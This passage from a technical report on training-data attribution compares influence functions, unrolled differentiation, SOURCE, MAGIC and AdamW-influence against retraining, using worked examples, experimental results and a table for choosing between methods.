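|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 63.2 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

The gradient method is almost exact for short continuations, and the influence function is almost exact for long ones. Wei and colleagues used short continuations, cutting the learning rate at least tenfold and training for at most half as many epochs as before. If the learning rate was constant within each run, the further training added between 0.25% and 5% to the sum of the learning rates. Even so, CG overtook the gradient methods on Folktables, a set of census records, as further training went on.

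The damping results fit this explanation too. Damping of 0.01 worked better than 0.001 for CG and LiSSA, and the similarity kept rising as damping increased. Under the 1/T rule, a short run needs heavy damping, and a heavily damped influence function ranks examples much as Grad-Dot does.

No method did well on CIFAR-10 or SST-2, and the quadratic model does not explain the low similarities there. On SST-2, nearly all the training sentences had true scores close to zero, and the same two sentences were the most influential for almost every test sentence. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because most of the benefit of averaging over seeds came from the first 10 or 20.

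The further-training scores used as the standard do seem to measure something useful. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of a fifth of the examples they were studying and tested whether the scores could identify the flipped ones. For a random pair of one flipped and one correct example, the scores ranked the two correctly 99.5% of the time on SST-2 but only 63% of the time on Folktables, compared with 50% by chance.

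Comparing runs from the same checkpoint removes differences in initialization, subtraction corrects for the extra training, and averaging reduces batch noise. The design doesn't vary how far the model had converged, since each dataset has only one starting checkpoint. Wei and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods may lose accuracy faster when the model is further from a stationary point. Repeating the experiment from several checkpoints of one run would test this.

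### Finding relevant text in language-model training data

Leave-one-out retraining with hundreds of seeds takes too much compute for language-model pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues instead tested whether influence functions find training text known to matter. They trained one GPT-2-style model on the full data and another on the data without any sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun. They kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly. They then used influence functions to search about five million candidates for the removed type of sentence.

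Removing the sentences often had a large effect. For words such as *any* and *ever*, which usually need a negative context, it lowered the accuracy of the largest model from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The table shows the highest share of relevant sentences among the ten with the highest scores, for models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Property | Best share among the top ten |
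|---|---|
| Quantifiers after *there is* or *there are* | 86% |
| Words such as *any* and *ever* | Up to 51% |
| Word order in *wh*-questions | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

These scores came from comparing a correct sentence with an almost identical incorrect one, which isolates the property better than scoring the correct sentence alone. A correct estimate can still produce a low share. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help the model with reflexive pronouns without containing one. However, BM25, a standard search method that matches words, found reflexives perfectly without using the model.

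The ground truth in this test is whether a sentence belongs to a group whose joint removal changes the model's answers, which is not one of the three quantities. Influence functions could therefore score well even if they ranked every sentence within the group wrongly.

The test also does not isolate the effect of stopping early. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models in separate runs on budgets from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and used a larger model for the larger budgets. For reflexives, the share of relevant sentences was significantly higher at the smaller budgets, while the other grammatical properties varied only modestly. More training, more data or a larger model might have caused the decline for reflexives. Each configuration used only one seed.

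K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical properties, and a method that ignores curvature was consistently the weakest. This reverses the early ranking in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The length of training probably explains some of the difference, because curvature has much more time to shape an example's effect over a whole pretraining run than over a short continuation.

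Sindlinger and colleagues also describe a more direct test by Dai and colleagues (2026), who retrained small language models after removing sentences with high influence scores. The removed sentences did not contain the grammatical pattern under study, but removing them lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. To some extent, then, the scores identified sentences that affected accuracy, even when those sentences gave only indirect evidence of the pattern.

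### Influence at successive checkpoints

Testing whether an early estimate remains valid later requires following a single run over time. Lee, Smith and colleagues did this with their two-layer linear network, in which the dog example first helped and later hurt learning about the sparrow. At each point, they took the true effect to be the effect on a run of that length.

The damped influence estimates changed in a similar way, which is direct evidence that the location gap can be large. An estimate from an early checkpoint could be roughly right for a run that stops there but have the wrong sign for a run that continues.

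Lee, Smith and colleagues used the Bayesian influence function to track how influences change during training. If the loss has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction, training approaches it gradually, and this measure reduces to the classical formula as the dataset grows. If the minima are flat, this equivalence no longer holds, and training can move through distinct stages with different influences. The loss can be nearly constant between stages, so a checkpoint may look converged shortly before an influence changes sign.

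Influence can also change within a few steps. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the true scores were noticeably more lopsided after 11 further steps than after 1, with a heavier tail of helpful examples. Schioppa and colleagues found that influence scores lose predictive power as BERT and ResNet continue training. This is consistent with such changes, but divergence between the runs could also cause it.

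### How well the causes of failure are established

The table lists the conditions under which estimates disagreed with retraining, and the main weakness in the evidence for each:

| Condition | Strength of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One retraining run per example | Strong for a small network | The seed test used unrolled differentiation |
| Gradient scores used for long continuations | Strong, across several datasets | The rate of decline varies for unknown reasons |
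| No weight decay | Good for small networks | Retraining may have been too short |
| Checkpoint from early in training | Good for small networks | No comparable test on a large network |
| Examples with moderate scores | Moderate | Similar scores lower the correlation anyway |
| Greater depth | Moderate | Deep networks may have converged less fully |
| Greater width | Weak | Theory for two-layer networks predicts the opposite |

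The evidence on early checkpoints comes mainly from the concrete-strength network, where influence functions and unrolled differentiation agreed more closely as training went on. That comparison used the exact Hessian and followed the same network over time, so it isolates the effect of stopping early better than any of the retraining tests do. It does not show how either method compares with retraining at each checkpoint.

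A more complete experiment would save several checkpoints of one run and compute the estimate at each with the same solver. It would then compare these estimates with the results of retraining from scratch to the same step and of retraining to convergence, both averaged over many seeds. The compute required is a serious obstacle. Wei and colleagues needed about 1,000 GPU-hours in total to train BERT for one further epoch in each of 5,000 runs. At the same speed, repeating all 19 epochs of fine-tuning in every run would take about 19,000 GPU-hours, and training to convergence would add to that.

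## Following the training run step by step

Unrolled differentiation and related methods follow the training run itself, so they do not assume convergence. But they need a record of the run, more computation, or both. They also introduce their own error, which tends to grow with the number of training steps.

### The unrolled formula

Writing out the SGD recursion for the response over all T steps gives

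r_T = Σ_j (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{j+1}H_{j+1}) η_j (N/B) δ_j ∇ℓₖ(θ_j).

As before, H_j is the Hessian on batch j, B is the batch size, and δ_j is 1 if batch j contains example k and 0 otherwise. In each term, the product in front carries the direct effect of one step forward to the end of the run.

We can use the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, this time running gradient descent from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. Two steps take θ to 2 and then to 3. The gradient of the value 10 is −10 at the first step and −8 at the second. The first step contributes 0.5 × (−10) = −5, which the second step halves to −2.5. The second step adds 0.5 × (−8) = −4, so the response is −6.5. (Gradient flow gave −5.9 at the same checkpoint, because steps this large only roughly approximate the flow.) The predicted effect of removing the value 10 is therefore −6.5/4, or about −1.63. Repeating the two steps without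 that value gives θ = 1.22, so the true change is −1.78.

Carrying the response forward requires a separate vector for every training example. Working backward usually takes less computation: start with the gradient of one test loss at the end of the run and multiply it by I − ηH at each step. A single backward pass then scores every training example for that test loss. Xu and Wu (2025) do this in *Dynamic Influence Tracker* without forming a Hessian. They compute the product of the Hessian and a vector directly, which takes time proportional to the batch size times the number of parameters.

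Storage is harder to avoid, because the backward pass uses the parameters from every step. At four bytes per parameter, saving a billion-parameter model at each of 10,000 steps takes 40 terabytes. According to Bae, Lin and colleagues, the largest model anyone had used exact unrolling on by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

Xu and Wu report correlations of up to 0.99 with leave-one-out retraining, and higher accuracy than influence functions on every dataset and model they compared. Their method can also measure an example's effect within a chosen window of training. An example's influence early in training correlated only weakly with its influence late in training. For finding corrupted examples, using a window near convergence worked better than using the whole run.

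### Tracking the removal itself

The unrolled prediction of −1.63 falls short of −1.78 because it extrapolates from a derivative. Luo, Ren and Barber (2023), in *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation*, track the full removal instead. Alongside the ordinary run θ_t, they update an approximate copy φ_t of the model without example k:

φ_{t+1} = φ_t − η_t [∇L₋ₖ(θ_t) + ∇²L₋ₖ(θ_t)(φ_t − θ_t)],

where L₋ₖ = L − ℓₖ/N is the loss without that example. The bracket is a first-order approximation to the gradient at φ_t, built from derivatives at θ_t, so all the copies share the same base point. For a quadratic loss the approximation is exact, and in the data-fitting example it gives the true change of −1.78. At convergence the method reproduces the Newton step.

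Under regularity conditions, Luo and colleagues prove accuracy guarantees at every iteration of gradient descent and SGD, even far from convergence. They measure accuracy against the leave-one-out run at the same iteration. Ghosh and colleagues had earlier bounded the error relative to the converged leave-one-out model, but their bound is useful only when the drift is small.

In a simulation with L2-regularized logistic regression and 1,000 examples, the new method was accurate throughout training. The Newton-step and influence-function formulas were badly wrong early in gradient descent, and still wrong after 1,000 iterations of SGD. The simulation doesn't directly test the checkpoint estimate, because both formulas include the leftover gradient, which moves their predictions toward the converged model. At θ = 3 in the data-fitting example, they predict 2 and 2.25 for the model without the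 value 10. The correct answer for the stopped run is 1.22, and the checkpoint estimate gives 1.25.

For n examples and p parameters, the method takes about np² operations per iteration of gradient descent, compared with n²p for running all n leave-one-out models. It therefore saves time only when there are many more examples than parameters. This makes it suitable for classical statistics but not for most neural networks, which have too many parameters.

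### SOURCE: dividing the run into segments

SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes unrolling affordable by treating the curvature and gradients as constant over long stretches of training. It divides the run into L segments. For segment l, it averages the Hessian, the example's gradient and the learning rate over a few saved checkpoints to get H̄_l, ḡ_l and η̄_l. If the segment has K_l steps, two formulas replace the long product:

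- Influence that builds up within the segment: b_l = (I − e^(−η̄_l K_l H̄_l)) H̄_l⁻¹ ḡ_l
- The factor that carries earlier influence through the segment: S_l = e^(−η̄_l K_l H̄_l)

With three segments, the response is approximately b₃ + S₃b₂ + S₃S₂b₁. Each segment erases earlier influence along high-curvature directions and keeps most of it along low-curvature ones. With one segment, the method is close to an influence function with damping equal to 1 divided by the flow time, but the method uses the average curvature and gradient instead of the final ones.

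The number of segments matters when curvature changes during training. On the loss ¼θ⁴ with example gradient cθ, the actual response at flow time 10 is 1.14c, and the undamped checkpoint estimate is 1.53c. With exact averages, one segment gives 0.78c and three equal segments give 1.10c. Three segments remove most of the one-segment error, even though the curvature falls by a factor of 21 during the run.

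Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on networks that had clearly not converged. They corrupted 30% of the concrete-strength and FashionMNIST data, then trained for only three epochs to avoid overfitting. They judged each method against actual retraining on random halves of the data. SOURCE did best on both tasks. Influence functions did worse than the gradient-based TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on networks trained close to convergence. This reversal is good evidence that stopping early made the influence functions less accurate.

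In a second test, Bae and colleagues trained networks in two stages on different data and estimated how the first-stage examples affected the final model. The checkpoint formula cannot separate the stages, so for influence functions they pooled the two datasets. For SOURCE, they used one segment per stage and computed S₂b₁, the first-stage influence that remains after the second stage. In both tests, SOURCE with a single trained model usually beat the other methods, even when the other methods' scores were averaged over ten models.

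On CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over ten models, another method had a higher LDS than SOURCE. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, probably in large part because of retraining noise.

The practical version uses EK-FAC, so like other Gauss–Newton estimates it misses any growth in the response that negative curvature causes. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes only L times as much for L segments.

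### MAGIC: the exact derivative

MAGIC differentiates a test loss through every update the optimizer made, without approximating the curvature. This includes changes in the optimizer's internal state, such as Adam's running averages. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom call the result the exact influence function. In this report's terms, it is the response of the run, projected onto one test loss.

An algorithm called REPLAY solves the storage problem by keeping only about log T states in memory at once and rerunning parts of training to recompute the others. In practice, the calculation for one test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

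Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initialization and data order, which removes retraining noise, and ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data. To test their method, MAGIC, they removed random subsets containing 1% of the training data and retrained. Its predictions had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions. The best existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the estimates from EK-FAC and TRAK were wrong by orders of magnitude.

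This comparison favours MAGIC to some extent, because the ground truth is the behaviour of one fixed run and only MAGIC uses the details of that run. Still, it shows that a linear prediction can work for a whole training run of a real network, so much of the failure of earlier methods must come from how they approximate the derivative rather than from linear extrapolation. The extrapolation does get worse as more data is removed, and accuracy was noticeably lower when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20%.

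MAGIC has two main limitations. First, it requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One can train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initialization, but this leaves out the effect of the data in those steps. Second, MAGIC requires a separate backward calculation for each test example, so 100 test examples take 300 to 500 times as much computation as training. With that much computation, one could retrain the model on hundreds of subsets instead.

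Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this second burden in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Differentiation is linear, so one backward calculation can start from a weighted combination of many test gradients. Their two methods, MAGE and SPELL, choose a small number of combinations and use them to estimate the scores for all test examples. Each combination also needs one forward pass of differentiation through the run. On a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters, each method beat the existing alternatives at the same budget on the measure it was designed for.

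### Three sources of error

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied how these methods go wrong. As ground truth, they left an example out of a single training step, kept everything else the same, and trained to the end. They divide the error into three classes:

- Configuration error, when the formula does not match the actual training procedure
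- Algorithm error, which comes from approximations such as the first-order expansion
- System error, from floating-point rounding and nondeterministic hardware

System error was small, and the largest configuration error came from the optimizer. Existing formulas assume SGD, but most modern models train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its gradients. Removing an example changes both the gradient and that average, so the product of I − ηH matrices no longer describes the run. Deng and colleagues' correction, AdamW-influence, tracks the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages together. It takes about three times the computation and working memory of the SGD formula.

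The table gives Spearman correlations with the ground truth for models trained with AdamW:

| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
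| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

When Deng and colleagues trained the small MNIST network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the result reversed, with the SGD formula scoring 0.707 and AdamW-influence 0.047. The gain therefore comes from matching the optimizer. This also matters for the checkpoint estimate, whose formula does not include the optimizer. The optimizer determines how quickly influence builds up in each direction, so it can change the response of a stopped run even when it would not change the minimum.

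### Learning rate and remaining steps

Even with the right optimizer, the correlation was only 0.205 for the small network at the highest learning rate shown, after a run of just 78 steps. Deng and colleagues found that the remaining error depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps left after the example appears. Larger steps take the parameters further from the point where the expansion is accurate, and each later step adds its own error. For examples that appeared just before the end, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates tested.

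The GPT-2 results fit this pattern. Going from 512 to 1,024 blocks of text lengthened the run from 48 to 96 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327, but at 0.00001 it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

Deng and colleagues call the number of remaining steps the trajectory length, which differs from the path length, the distance the parameters travel. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the path length of gradient descent almost unchanged but doubles the trajectory length. A run close to a minimum can also continue for thousands of steps while adding very little path length.

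Their experiments do not fully separate the two. They kept the number of steps fixed when they lowered the learning rate, so the parameters also moved less. AdamW moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 78 steps move a parameter by less than about 0.001, so the method was most accurate on networks that had barely trained.

The error does not necessarily grow with the number of steps. An error that arises at one step passes through all the later ones, as the response does. Positive curvature shrinks it, so the total error can level off, while negative curvature can make it grow exponentially. Deng and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether the total error would level off.

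Their method also approximates the Hessian by averaging products of individual gradients, which may cause some of the algorithm error. MAGIC avoids this approximation, which may be one reason it predicted whole runs much better. However, MAGIC's tests removed many examples at once, and the effects of removing many examples are easier to rank than the effect of one example at one step.

Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. Let u be the parameter change that AdamW-influence predicts at a given step, and v_i the running average of squared gradients for parameter i. The error that this step adds to parameter i is roughly proportional to

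η (‖u‖²/√v_i + (Hu)_i²/v_i).

Adding this up over the remaining steps gives the error proxy. Both terms grow with the square of the predicted change, as expected for the error in a linear approximation. The second term arises because AdamW rescales its steps. Adding the errors directly assumes that later steps neither shrink nor magnify them, which is reasonable only if the curvature has little effect over those steps.

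The proxy had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error across 4,992 training examples in each of four MNIST settings. This may be partly because examples with large effects also have large errors. The proxy is still useful for finding the least trustworthy scores, and it takes only one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

The same trade-off appears when a developer uses these scores to choose training data during the run. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's later effect but adds more error. In the small MNIST network, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

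### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

The most demanding test so far is *MathaMAGICal*, in which Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to language models of 86 and 152 million parameters learning arithmetic from scratch. They trained the models on single operations and on problems that require multiplying and then adding, and tested them on 200 problems that require adding and then multiplying.

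MAGIC failed over the full training run of an 86-million-parameter model. As it worked backward through training, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², while the largest single-precision number is about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the size of the gradient during this backward calculation made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. With 12 retraining subsets per run, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

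Shorter windows worked much better. With 256 blocks of text per step, 100-step windows of the smaller model had an LDS of 0.57 to 0.94. The LDS fell to 0.28 at 200 steps and to −0.08 at 400 steps. Smaller batches also did badly, with an LDS of 0.08 at 64 blocks per step. But smaller batches meant more steps for the same amount of data, so the effect of batch size cannot be separated from the effect of the number of steps in this experiment.

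The training recipe also determined whether the derivative was usable. One important setting was the small constant in the denominator of the Adam update, which Lee and colleagues call damping, though it is unrelated to the damping of the Hessian. With the constant at zero, a short window gave undefined scores, and with 0.000001 it gave an LDS of 0.96. When they raised the constant to 0.0001 or more to try to stabilize the full run, the model failed to learn arithmetic and solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 under the ordinary recipe. With Muon, a different optimizer, the model solved 194, and a short window gave an LDS of 0.84. They found no setting that let the model learn arithmetic and also gave stable scores for the full run.

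Accuracy also varied with the stage of learning. In the larger model, the median LDS was 0.99 in three of the four windows and 0.86 in the one that began when the model could solve only 17 test problems. The first-order prediction may be least reliable just as a new ability appears, but all four windows came from one run. In the smaller model, the LDS was 0.61 before the ability appeared and 0.93 once it was present.

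Even a valid window score can be a poor guide to how a whole category of data affects the model. The worked examples had an average score close to zero because helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled out. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training for eight epochs, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of blocks at random. Removing an entire category for thousands of steps is far outside the range of a linear prediction over 100 steps.

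### Choosing between the checkpoint formula and the run

The records that a developer kept usually narrow the choice first:

| Method | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint estimate | Final model and training data | One inverse-Hessian product per test example |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints and the learning rates | About one influence calculation per checkpoint |
| AdamW-influence | Gradients and optimizer states from every step | Three times the SGD version |
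| MAGIC | A run that can be repeated exactly | Three to five training runs per test example |
| Iterative approximate cross-validation | Parameters from every step | About np² operations per step |

If only the final model is available, the checkpoint estimate is the only option in the table. It is also a sensible choice after a long run that ended close to a minimum with positive curvature, where the response and the converged influence nearly agree. When estimating the converged influence, following the run can make the estimate less accurate, as Blondel and colleagues found for ridge regression.

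For a run that stopped well short of convergence, SOURCE is a reasonable default because it needs few records and handles many test examples. MAGIC is better for studying a few predictions closely, if training is smooth and not too long. Fine-tuning often meets both conditions. In a short fine-tuning run, the checkpoint estimate can be far too large along low-curvature directions, even if the gradient is small.

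It is sometimes hard to predict how much computation these methods need. Lee and colleagues planned to include SOURCE in their comparison, but it was still processing its first segment when it exceeded a 24-hour limit.

For long pretraining runs, the evidence supports exact unrolling only over short windows, and each window leaves out the effect of everything the model learned earlier. Checking the scores against retraining also takes a lot of compute. For each window of the larger model, Lee and colleagues retrained 48 times on about 51,000 blocks of text, which adds up to roughly 40% of the data processed in the original run.
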